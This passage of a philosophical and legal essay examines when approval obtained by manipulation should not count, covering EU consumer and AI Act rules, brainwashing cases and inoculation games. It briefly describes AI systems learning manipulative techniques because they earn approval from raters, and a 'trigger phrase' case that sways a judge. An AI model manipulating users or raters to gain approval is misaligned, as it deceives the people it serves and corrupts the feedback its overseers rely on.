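The hardest case for this view is Beth, who was kind until psychologists gave her Chuck's values overnight. They didn't need to give her any false beliefs, but we would still need to discount her approval the next morning. A defender can reasonably reply that the operation was a terrible assault but not an exploit, because it bypassed her judgment instead of misleading it. But the point of calling something an exploit is to say when approval should not count, and this use of the word leaves out Beth's case.

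The rival view is that exploits of value are a distinct kind of exploit because they succeed by replacing the standard the person would use to detect them. This explains why Beth's approval should not count even if she has made no mistake. But childhood, friendship and parenthood also replace people's standards, often without giving them an argument, so anyone who holds this view needs a way to distinguish those influences from the operation.

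The criteria above do this fairly well for Beth, who could not leave or hear objections and would have refused if asked beforehand. They do it much less well for the novel, whose readers chose to open it and could have stopped reading. So the case for a distinct kind of exploit is strong when someone else controls the change, but weak when the person remains free throughout.

### What moral realists can add

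Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the slaveholder may have discovered a truth, and there may be a correct answer about whether the novel's readers did too. We could then let y be the true moral verdict and apply the classifier's definition to values as well as pictures. A realist can say that the murderous Beth is wrong even if she would approve of her values after any amount of reflection. Realists can also repeat the complaint about methods that work whatever the message, since these lead people to moral falsehoods as easily as to truths.

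Anti-realists deny that there is an independent moral truth. They can still say that slavery is wrong and act on it, but they are judging the slaveholder by their own values, and he can do the same to them. They can also object to changing someone's values through lies, drugs or confinement. Some would call a person mistaken if an improved version of that person would disagree, although choosing what counts as an improvement is circular. But if two people's improved selves still disagree, an anti-realist has no further standard by which only one of them is right.

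Realism doesn't settle which moral claims are true. A slaveholder and an abolitionist could both be confident realists, just as Wegener and his critics agreed that there was a fact about whether continents move. Someone can also hold the right values without having acquired them legitimately. If a sect had drugged the slaveholder into opposing slavery, a realist could say that his new view was right but that he had come to it illegitimately, much as the friend's lie led to the discovery of a real leak in the boiler.

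Realists could look for reliable methods of argument and discussion by checking which ones tended to turn people against slavery, which nearly everyone now accepts was wrong. They could then give those methods more weight on questions that are still open. To a realist, this is like trying out a medical test on patients whose diagnosis doctors already know. An anti-realist could run the same comparison, but would describe it as finding the methods that lead people to values we already hold. Either way, a method that worked on slavery might not work on a question such as how we should treat animals.

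## How law defines manipulation without asking what is true

Courts and regulators have to decide whether a seller manipulated a customer, and they have to do so without first working out what the customer should have wanted. They mostly look at how the seller influenced the decision and whether the customer would otherwise have decided differently. They can find manipulation even if the product is good and everything the seller said is true.

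The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are always unfair, and the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) quotes part of the list in *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024). A trader may not explicitly tell consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy, even if this is true. The next item on the list does depend on the truth, because it bans giving consumers the false impression that they have won a prize.

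### The average consumer

Practices that are not on the list need a case-by-case assessment. The directive's general rule bans a practice if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour, or is likely to. A practice does this if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Let x be the seller's offer, x* the same offer without the suspect practice, and A the decision of an average consumer. The distortion is then

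A(x, c) = buy, but A(x*, c) ≠ buy.

A(x*, c) is only what the average consumer would do if the seller behaved properly, not a verdict after reflection like R(x), so nobody has to decide whether buying was wise.

The directive applies this idea to two main kinds of unfair practice. One is misleading practices, which include false statements and correct information presented in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer. Suppose a furniture shop truthfully announces that it has only three sofas left, but a lorry brings three more every night. The notice gives customers a false idea of how soon they must decide. Sellers can also mislead by leaving out important information, or by giving it unclearly or too late.

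Aggressive practices work through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means using a position of power to pressure consumers, even without threatening force, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Courts deciding whether a practice is aggressive consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. An undertaker who presses a grieving family to buy the most expensive coffin could fall under this rule without saying anything untrue.

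The average consumer is a fictional person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, given social, cultural and linguistic factors. Courts use their own judgment to decide how this person would react and don't need a survey. A practice that would mislead only a very credulous person is generally lawful. If a trader targets a particular group, the standard is the average member of that group.

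### A loan with insurance attached

The Italian lender Compass Banca offered people an insurance policy as they signed a loan contract. The insurance was optional and covered risks unrelated to the loan, but Italy's competition authority found that borrowers widely believed the two came as a single offer (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*). The authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two contracts. Compass Banca proposed other measures, and in 2019 the authority fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice.

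When the company appealed, an Italian court asked the CJEU whether the average consumer is a perfectly rational buyer or someone with limited attention and memory. The CJEU answered in November 2024 that cognitive biases can affect the average consumer. But the risk of a bias does not by itself make a practice unfair. It must also be shown that, in the specific situation, the practice would substantially change the behaviour of a reasonably informed and careful person. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently.

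Such proof might involve an experiment. Suppose 400 of 1,000 borrowers buy the insurance when they sign both contracts together, but only 250 of another 1,000 do when they have to wait a week. If the groups are alike, the timing accounts for about 150 purchases, though some of the people who waited may have wanted the insurance and forgotten about it. The court would still have to decide how the average borrower would react, and it couldn't settle that with a percentage, because the directive's preamble rejects a statistical definition of the average consumer.

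The CJEU also had to classify the practice of presenting the loan and the insurance so that they seemed inseparable. It called this "framing", a term that in the disease problem means rewording a choice. As the blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) explains, the CJEU held that the practice is not undue influence in itself, because it doesn't involve pressure. It could still be misleading if it gave borrowers the impression that they couldn't have the loan without the insurance, and the Italian courts had to decide whether it did. If the practice was unfair, the authority could order a cooling-off period, unless an equally effective measure would restrict the company less.

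A court can treat framing that makes the insurance seem compulsory as deception, because it creates a false belief about a contract. This would be harder with the disease problem, where the two descriptions lead people to choose differently although neither is false.

### Five conditions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes much of its language from the 2005 directive but applies beyond buying and selling. Article 5(1)(a) bans selling, supplying or using an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

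- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- **Distortion.** The aim or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
- **Impaired ability.** The distortion works by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- **A changed decision.** They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
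- **Harm.** The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission reads each condition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation.

The original proposal for the EU AI Act's ban covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that a video shows too briefly for viewers to notice. The wording was widened after amendments from the European Parliament, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban can also cover influence that people notice but cannot resist, so it avoids some objections to philosophical accounts that require manipulation to be hidden.

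In the Commission's view, a system can manipulate "purposefully" even if nobody intended it to. It can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn approval from the people who rate its answers. Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

To assess distortion under the AI Act, authorities should normally consider the average member of the affected group. But the Commission allows them to consider a particular person if the average is unhelpful, for instance because the system tailors its messages to each user.

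Under the Commission's demanding account of an informed decision, people must understand the relevant information, including their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Few people know this much about even an ordinary advertisement, so the requirement that the impairment be appreciable has to exclude many cases.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises normally fall below the threshold, while serious injuries reach it. In one example, a well-being chatbot encourages users to exercise excessively without rest or water, and some can be expected to follow the advice and suffer heart attacks. The ban would apply even if the provider never intended the harm. The 2005 directive has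 no such threshold, so a practice can be unlawful under it even if it costs each customer very little.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It prohibits AI systems that exploit that vulnerability, distort the person's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The prohibition can apply even if the system uses no special technique and doesn't impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and a program that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor neighbourhoods. Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social situation, since anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

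### What counts as lawful persuasion

The European Commission contrasts manipulation with persuasion that is open about its aims, gives people accurate and relevant information, and leaves them free to decide. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. In most cases, the Commission writes, manipulation is covert and leads people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of what was influencing them. This description is close to the reflective endorsement definition.

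Consent can make an otherwise suspect technique acceptable. A language course may use subliminal methods if it is open about them and users freely agree. Like a smoker who pays a hypnotist, the students have chosen an influence they won't notice at the time. Advertising is not inherently manipulative, even if an AI system personalises it. But a company manipulates people if it secretly detects their emotions so that it can offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

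The Commission also describes a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the benefits to health outweigh any temporary discomfort, so it isn't likely to cause significant harm. That conclusion is easy to accept because nearly everyone agrees that smoking is bad for people. If the chatbot used the same techniques to make people pray more often, whether it had harmed them would depend partly on what one thinks of prayer.

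Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller firms can face a lower limit. The Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but no published decision appears to have applied point (a) or (b) to manipulation yet. The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

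The EU amended Article 5 in 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes two bans that took effect on 2 December. They cover AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These rules apply even if no one believes the image or makes a decision because of it.

### Deceptive design and the American tests

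Other laws use different combinations of these conditions. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Such designs are called dark patterns. One example is letting people join a service with one click but making them work through six pages to leave. The article doesn't apply to practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers.

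In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has separate tests for deception and unfairness. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. Under the unfairness test, which Congress wrote into law in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. An app that lets a child spend hundreds of dollars without a parent's permission could be unfair even if it never tells the parent anything false.

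The California Consumer Privacy Act defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing users' autonomy, decision-making or choice. If a company uses one to get users to agree to the use of their data, their agreement isn't valid consent. A definition of an exploit is meant to have the same consequence, so that approval obtained through an exploit doesn't count. The regulations also require that protecting one's privacy be no harder than giving it up. A regulator can check this by counting the steps each choice takes, without deciding how much privacy people should want.

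| Rule | Must the practice mislead people? | Must it be likely to cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 directive, misleading practices | Yes | No, a changed decision is enough |
| 2005 directive, aggressive practices | No | No, a changed decision is enough |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | Yes, significant harm |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No | No |
| FTC deception test | Yes | No separate proof, if the practice is material |
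| FTC unfairness test | No | Yes, substantial injury |
| California's rule on dark patterns | No | No |

### Where truth still matters

Truth matters most directly in cases of deception. The FTC has to know what a product does before it can say that an advertisement misleads buyers. The preamble to the 2005 directive says courts and authorities should have the power to make traders produce evidence for their factual claims. A company that advertises a cream as a cure for eczema may therefore have to show that it works.

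A false statement alone is not enough to breach the AI Act's ban on deceptive techniques. A chatbot that occasionally gives false information may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and taken reasonable precautions, particularly if the chatbot is neither intended nor used for sensitive matters such as health or elections. Under the reflective endorsement definition, by contrast, an innocent mistake can be an exploit.

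Whether a statement is true can also affect whether it causes harm. If an AI system gave the geologist's warning about the slope and the slope was safe, the villagers might abandon their farms for nothing. An authority would have to find out whether the slope was safe before deciding whether the warning had harmed them.

### The five test cases under the AI Act

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, so suppose a chatbot delivers each of the five inputs. These are the likely results under Article 5(1)(a).

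| Case | Banned technique? | Impaired ability and a changed decision? | Significant harm? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrase | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the judge approves | Banned if the harm is serious |
| Flawed plan | Only if the system misleads the judge about the error, and not just incidentally | Probably | Possible | Depends on how the error arose |
| Unwelcome truth | No, if the system presents it openly | Changed decision, but no impairment | Unlikely | Lawful persuasion |
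| Novel | Probably not | Unclear | Disputed | Probably lawful |
| Selected brief | Unclear | Hard to prove | Depends on the subject | Uncertain |

If the trigger phrase makes someone approve a slightly more expensive sandwich, Article 5(1)(a) probably doesn't apply because the harm is too small, though nobody would call the approval legitimate. The harm threshold limits which practices the EU punishes with very large fines, and a definition of an exploit doesn't need such a threshold.

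The selected brief is a hard case because all its statements are true and the Act has no separate rule against testing thousands of drafts. An authority could ask whether the system learned to exploit a bias. Even if the brief won more approval than a plain paraphrase, the authority would still have to show that the brief impaired people's ability to decide.

The novel might make readers stop giving to charity, and people who would have received that help could suffer serious harm. An altruist would count this against the novel, while an egoist might deny that declining to help someone harms them. The Act mentions harm to other people but doesn't settle that dispute.

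### Why the tests suit purchases better than politics

Instead of a true answer, these laws use some mixture of how a typical person would act, what people would have decided otherwise, and whether they were harmed. Each substitute works fairly well for a loan. Most borrowers want to borrow cheaply and avoid paying for things they don't need, so a court can reasonably predict what a typical borrower would do. The court can also ask how many people would still have bought the insurance if the seller had presented the same loan plainly. If borrowers lost money, their bank statements show how much.

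Even for purchases, defining the typical person is partly a value judgment. *Who is the average consumer?* argues that deciding how careful this person is means deciding how much protection consumers should have. But courts can decide this without agreeing on what makes a life good, because consumer law usually deals with a limited decision about a particular product.

Voters don't share a purpose in the same way. One wants lower taxes and another wants better hospitals, and both may be well informed. A court could identify the majority view, but persuading people to reject it wouldn't by itself make a campaign manipulative. The counterfactual test doesn't help much either, because every successful political speech leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A speech also has no neutral version to compare it with, as a price list does.

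Harm can still work as a test when people with very different politics agree on what is harmful. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that exploits migrants' discontent to push them towards violent extremism. But if a chatbot persuades someone to vote for higher taxes, some people will lose money and others will get better schools, so calling the result harmful means taking a side in the election.

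EU law on political advertising mostly avoids these questions. As the Commission describes it, a 2024 regulation requires political advertisements to carry a label and information about the targeting used. Online advertisers need explicit consent to use people's personal data for targeting, and may not build profiles from especially sensitive categories of data. An authority can enforce these rules without deciding whether an advertisement changed anyone's vote, or whether the change was for the better.

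The difficulty is greatest for moral persuasion. Suppose an abolitionist's pamphlet convinces a slaveholder to free the people he has enslaved. A typical slaveholder would have kept them, so the pamphlet has changed his decision, and he has lost most of his wealth. If the pamphlet also makes him feel guilty and afraid of damnation, someone could accuse the abolitionist of using a manipulative technique. A court that counted his lost wealth as significant harm would have to treat enslaved people as his property, which is the claim the abolitionist was trying to refute.

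## When calling a view manipulated is a way to dismiss it

Suppose the slaveholder's neighbours say the abolitionist used a pamphlet to manipulate him into freeing the people he had enslaved. He answers that he has thought about it for two years and has never been surer of anything. They take his certainty as a sign of how well the pamphlet worked.

The neighbours' reasoning has five steps:

1. His new view is badly wrong.
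2. Nobody would accept a view this wrong unless someone had manipulated them.
3. So someone manipulated him.
4. Successful manipulation leaves people sincerely convinced.
5. So his sincere conviction doesn't count against the charge, and even supports it.

Without an external standard, he can't disprove step 1 with a fact the neighbours would have to accept. Step 4 is true, as the case of Beth and the psychologists suggests, but by itself it only means that asking him is a poor test. The neighbours could still look at what he read and whom he argued with. Step 2 makes the charge unfalsifiable because it treats the view itself as proof of manipulation, however he reached it. If he shows that he read every defence of slavery he could find, the neighbours can answer that only a manipulated reader would have found those defences unconvincing.

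Step 5 also misreads the evidence. Suppose 90% of people who were manipulated into a view would say they sincerely hold it, and 90% of people who reached it through good reasons would say the same. Then his saying so doesn't change the odds that he was manipulated. It could support the charge only if manipulated people were more likely to say it, and in that case any sign of doubt would have to count against the charge. But the neighbours would probably treat doubt as a sign that he half knows someone tricked him.

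Accusers can use most of the definitions in the same way. Neighbours who favour reflective endorsement, for example, can say that he would reject the pamphlet if he reflected properly, and then refuse to count his reflection as proper until he rejects it.

### A general and a mail fraud

Soviet psychiatrists reasoned about dissidents in a similar way, but attributed their views to illness rather than manipulation. In 1969 the authorities arrested Petro Grigorenko, a former general who campaigned for the Crimean Tatars' right to return to their homeland. A panel of psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. A second panel, at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, diagnosed a paranoid disorder marked by ideas about reforming the state. To explain why the first panel had found him sane, it said that orderly behaviour and coherent speech were typical of the disorder. Incoherent speech would probably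 have counted as evidence of illness too. Grigorenko spent most of the next five years in psychiatric hospitals. After he moved to the United States, psychiatrists there examined him and found no mental illness.

Americans also disputed whether new religious movements brainwashed their members. The dispute reached the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *United States v. Fishman* (1990). Steven Fishman faced eleven counts of mail fraud for obtaining money from settlements of shareholder lawsuits. His defence was insanity, and he wanted two experts, the psychologist Margaret Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe, to testify that the Church of Scientology's techniques of influence had helped cause his state of mind. Fishman disputed the prosecution's claim that he had joined the Church only after committing most of the offences. The judge had to decide whether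 scientists generally accepted the experts' theory.

The theory dated from the Korean War. Edward Hunter, a journalist and CIA operative, used the word "brainwashing" to explain why some American prisoners seemed to adopt their captors' beliefs. Robert Lifton and Edgar Schein then studied the prisoners more carefully, and Schein concluded that "coercive persuasion" could happen wherever physical, social or psychological forces kept a person from leaving. The judge observed that a scale of coerciveness this broad would also include college fraternities, the armed forces and Alcoholics Anonymous. Singer and Ofshe went further and claimed that persuasion without force could overcome a person's free will, and that they could determine exactly how much pressure a given personality could withstand.

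The judge compared a mugger with a harmless beggar. Nearly everyone hands money to a mugger with a knife, while only some people give to a beggar, so we can infer from people's behaviour that the mugger coerces them. Persuasion without threats is more like begging. Scientists had not agreed on whether it could take away free will, which nobody can observe directly, or on how to measure the loss.

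Later in the 1980s controversy, people could cite figures such as those from the sociologist Eileen Barker, who had followed more than 1,000 people who attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% of them did not join, which counts heavily against the idea that the workshops used an irresistible technique. It doesn't rule out deception, since a deceptive technique might work on only one person in ten.

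Both sides in Fishman's case produced many respected psychologists and sociologists. The American Psychological Association had asked Singer to lead a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion. In 1987, before the task force finished, the association joined a legal brief that said Singer's theory was not a meaningful scientific concept. It then withdrew its name to wait for the report, and in 1988 it rejected the report for lacking scientific merit. The American Sociological Association also joined a brief against the theory and withdrew after some members, including Ofshe, protested. The judge found that the experts disagreed even about whether there was a consensus, and excluded the testimony about brainwashing. Singer could still give an opinion on Fishman's sanity if it didn't rely on the theory.

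The ruling left open whether brainwashing happens and whether the Church had interfered with Fishman's judgment. Lack of agreement is also a weak objection to a theory, as Wegener's case shows. *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Evidence in Light of Daubert* makes a better one. It applies the standard that the US Supreme Court set for scientific evidence in 1993, and argues that most brainwashing evidence is not falsifiable and has no reliable error rate. An expert who can explain every convert as a victim gives a jury no way to identify a convert who was not manipulated.

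### Warnings that come before the evidence

A group can also prepare its members to dismiss criticism they haven't heard yet. *Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) starts from the idea that when we are justified in believing a speaker, we are generally also justified in assuming that the speaker has considered a large and representative share of the evidence. Speakers can take advantage of this by saying, in effect, "my opponents will tell you q, but I say p".

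*Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) repeats one of Begby's examples. In 2015 the American broadcaster Bill O'Reilly said that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were machines replacing workers and the cost of doing business. A viewer who later hears Obama's explanation may assume that O'Reilly has already weighed it, although O'Reilly never said what was wrong with it. Begby argues that it can be rational for the viewer to discount the explanation.

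Suppose a newspaper reports that the leader of a sect steals from its members. Without any warning from the leader, members would expect such a report 80% of the time if he were guilty and 20% of the time if he were innocent, so it should multiply the odds of guilt by 4. But he has warned them that newspapers tell this lie about every honest prophet. Members who fully believe the warning expect the report 80% of the time even if he is innocent, so it doesn't change the odds. Members who give the warning a 50% chance of being right expect the report 50% of the time if he is innocent, so it multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6.

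Butzer objects that the warning's force depends entirely on how much reason the hearer has to trust the speaker over the later critics. If a stranger tells us the time and adds that other people may give a different one, we should trust the stranger less than we would without the warning. A law professor's warning about bad legal arguments may justify ignoring a pundit who repeats them, but not another professor of equal standing who does. The calculation supports Butzer's point, since the effect depends on how far members believe the leader. But someone who grew up in the sect may have had good reasons to trust him, if everyone they relied on vouched for him. Begby thinks there may be nothing wrong with the intellectual character of people who form their beliefs this way.

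The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust outsiders, from epistemic bubbles, whose members just haven't heard the other side. Giving people in a bubble the missing information may be enough to change their minds. Giving it to people in an echo chamber can backfire, because their leader predicted that outsiders would say such things, and each criticism seems to confirm the prediction.

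Warnings about manipulation are especially useful to an echo chamber. Telling members that outsiders will make a particular claim only prepares them for that claim, whereas calling outsiders master manipulators covers every argument they could make, and makes the good ones look most suspicious. But honest warnings take the same form. A bank that tells customers to expect a convincing call from a fraudster is also discrediting the caller's evidence in advance, and customers are right to believe the bank.

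### Sharper judgment or more suspicion?

Some psychologists warn people about manipulation techniques instead of opponents. In *Bad News*, an online game that takes about 15 minutes, players gather followers by spreading fake news with six techniques, such as emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19. Early studies reported that people rated false headlines as less believable after playing.

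The same thing would happen if players had simply become suspicious of everything. Suppose a reader judges 100 true headlines and 100 false ones.

| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 80 | 40 | 140 |
| After the game | 60 | 20 | 140 |

The reader now catches 80 false headlines instead of 60, but rejects 40 true ones instead of 20. If 190 of the 200 headlines were true, as is more likely in ordinary life, the same change would reduce correct judgments from 158 to 122.

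Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five earlier papers to separate the two effects. Their measure of discrimination is roughly the chance that someone rates a random true headline above a random false one, which is 0.5 for someone guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. They separately measured how inclined people were to call headlines false in general. The table gives the average changes, in standard deviations, for people who played one of the games and for comparison groups who played *Tetris* or no game.

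| | Players | Comparison groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | +0.17 | +0.09 | 0.08, not significant |
| Suspicion | +0.57 | +0.16 | 0.41, significant |

In one of the five papers, discrimination between true and false headlines rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91, among 13,564 participants with usable data. But the study had no comparison group, and Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that the study's true headlines were about well-known events, while its researchers had made up the false ones.

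*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports new data from four teams of students, who each repeated one of the original experiments with more true tweets, testing 353 people altogether. The game lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true ones by 0.51. A study in India had found a clear gain in people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues varied the order of the sets with 150 Indian participants, they found no significant change in that ability or in suspicion.

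Defenders of the games have a substantial reply in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, found this fairly persuasive but noted that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognise, pooling more of them would not correct it.

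Practice with feedback may improve the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises that told players how well they had done. In one of these experiments, the gain in discrimination was small, at 0.06 standard deviations by Seabrooke's calculation, but players without the exercises didn't improve at all.

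It is therefore unclear how much the games sharpen people's judgment. Teaching people to be more suspicious may be a mistake, because they already tend to be suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 194,438 participants and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

These researchers could argue about how well people told true headlines from false ones because they knew which were true. Nobody could score a course on spotting manipulation in moral arguments that way. If students called more arguments manipulative afterwards, they might have become more perceptive or just harder to persuade, and their teachers might see either as a success.

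### Fighting manipulation with manipulation

In a 2018 discussion of adversarial examples for human values, Wei Dai did not want to corrupt the values of people with roughly the same moral outlook as Dai's. But Dai "might be ok" with trying to manipulate someone whose values were very likely to be wrong, such as a person who cares only about the glory of their god, especially if that person was trying to do the same to Dai.

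That person could say the same about Dai. Each thinks the other's values are very likely wrong, so each has permission to manipulate the other. The self-defence condition doesn't restrain them much, because each may mistake the other's ordinary arguments for manipulation. Both could then start manipulating in what they believe is self-defence.

Dai was hedging in a comment thread, not proposing a rule, and it is reasonable to think that deception is sometimes justified. Most people would lie to a man with an axe who asked where his intended victim was hiding. But the lie is justified because it prevents a murder, regardless of where the man got his values. That justification gives the liar no reason to treat anything the man later agrees to as his considered opinion.

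"Deprogrammers" in the United States show what can happen when people act on such a theory. In the 1970s, some parents paid them to seize adult children who had joined new religions and hold them until they gave up their faith. The deprogrammers used confinement and constant pressure, the same methods they accused cults of using. In *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980), a student sued over 16 days of this treatment. She had resisted at first, then seemed to cooperate, and returned to her religious friends when it was over. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected her claim of false imprisonment. It found that her parents reasonably believed a cult had impaired her judgment, and that she had gone along with them for most of the time. The court thus gave more weight to her agreement in confinement than to her initial refusal.

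### Making the charge answerable

An accuser can avoid the neighbours' mistake by citing evidence other than the view itself. "The recruiters told her it was a language course" does this, unlike "She was brainwashed", because other people can check it. Naming a technique is not always enough. Singer and Ofshe named several but could not convince other scientists that they knew when those techniques would overcome someone's judgment.

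Accusers can also apply the same test to their own side. Graham's students could see that the game lowered trust in general only because they had included enough true tweets. Similarly, a campaigner who accuses opponents of exploiting guilt could ask someone neutral to read 20 leaflets from each side with the names removed. If 12 of the opponents' leaflets and 11 of the campaigner's own appeal to guilt, the campaigner can't dismiss only the opponents for it. (The symmetry test does something similar for the process that produced a message.)

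It also helps to say in advance what would refute the charge of manipulation. The slaveholder's neighbours could agree to withdraw it if he can state their best argument fairly and explain why he rejects it. They may still think he is wrong, but they would have to say why. The Serbsky panel set no comparable test that could have shown Grigorenko was well.

Finally, the accuser can answer the argument anyway. The abolitionist may have exaggerated for effect, but the neighbours can't judge from that whether slavery is cruel. People can't be expected to answer every argument, since some are very long and an obfuscated one may contain a flaw that nobody can find. Someone who can't answer an argument can still decline to be persuaded without accusing anybody of a trick, as Scott Alexander does with theories about the Bronze Age.

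Beth's friends can meet these demands. They can point to the operation, they would object to it whatever values the psychologists had implanted, and they would have to withdraw the charge if they learned that no operation had taken place. An altruist who calls the novel manipulative has no such evidence, because the novel's techniques are ordinary. The altruist would do better to argue against egoism.

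### What victims lose if nobody may make the charge

If we never said that someone's sincere view was the product of manipulation, we would avoid all these abuses, but we would also protect some manipulators. Suppose a man creates an echo chamber of two people by convincing his partner that her memory is failing, taking over her money and warning her that her friends want to turn her against him. She may defend him sincerely for years, and if her friends must accept what she says as final, they can do little for her. If she later leaves and complains, he can reply that she agreed to everything and can't prove what went on in her own head. He would then be using the objection that charges of manipulation are unfalsifiable to protect himself.

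A woman can have a legal complaint against a controlling partner whether or not her opinion of him was correct. Since 2015, controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative has been a crime in England and Wales. Prosecutors have to show that the behaviour was repeated or continuous, that it had a serious effect on the victim, such as making her fear violence on at least two occasions, and that the accused knew or ought to have known it would. They can use bank records and messages as evidence.

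Former members of religious groups sometimes have this kind of complaint too. David Molko and Tracy Leal said that recruiters for the Unification Church had denied any connection with it, and that by the time they learned the truth they no longer felt able to leave. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California allowed their fraud claim to go to trial, although psychologists disagreed about whether the group could have had such power over them.

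Deprogrammers had seized both Molko and Leal before they sued, so the church could argue that the complaint came from the deprogrammers. Asking Molko and Leal how sincere they were could not settle that question. But whether the recruiters had lied about who they were did not depend on Molko's and Leal's state of mind, and other people the same recruiters had approached could say what the recruiters had told them.
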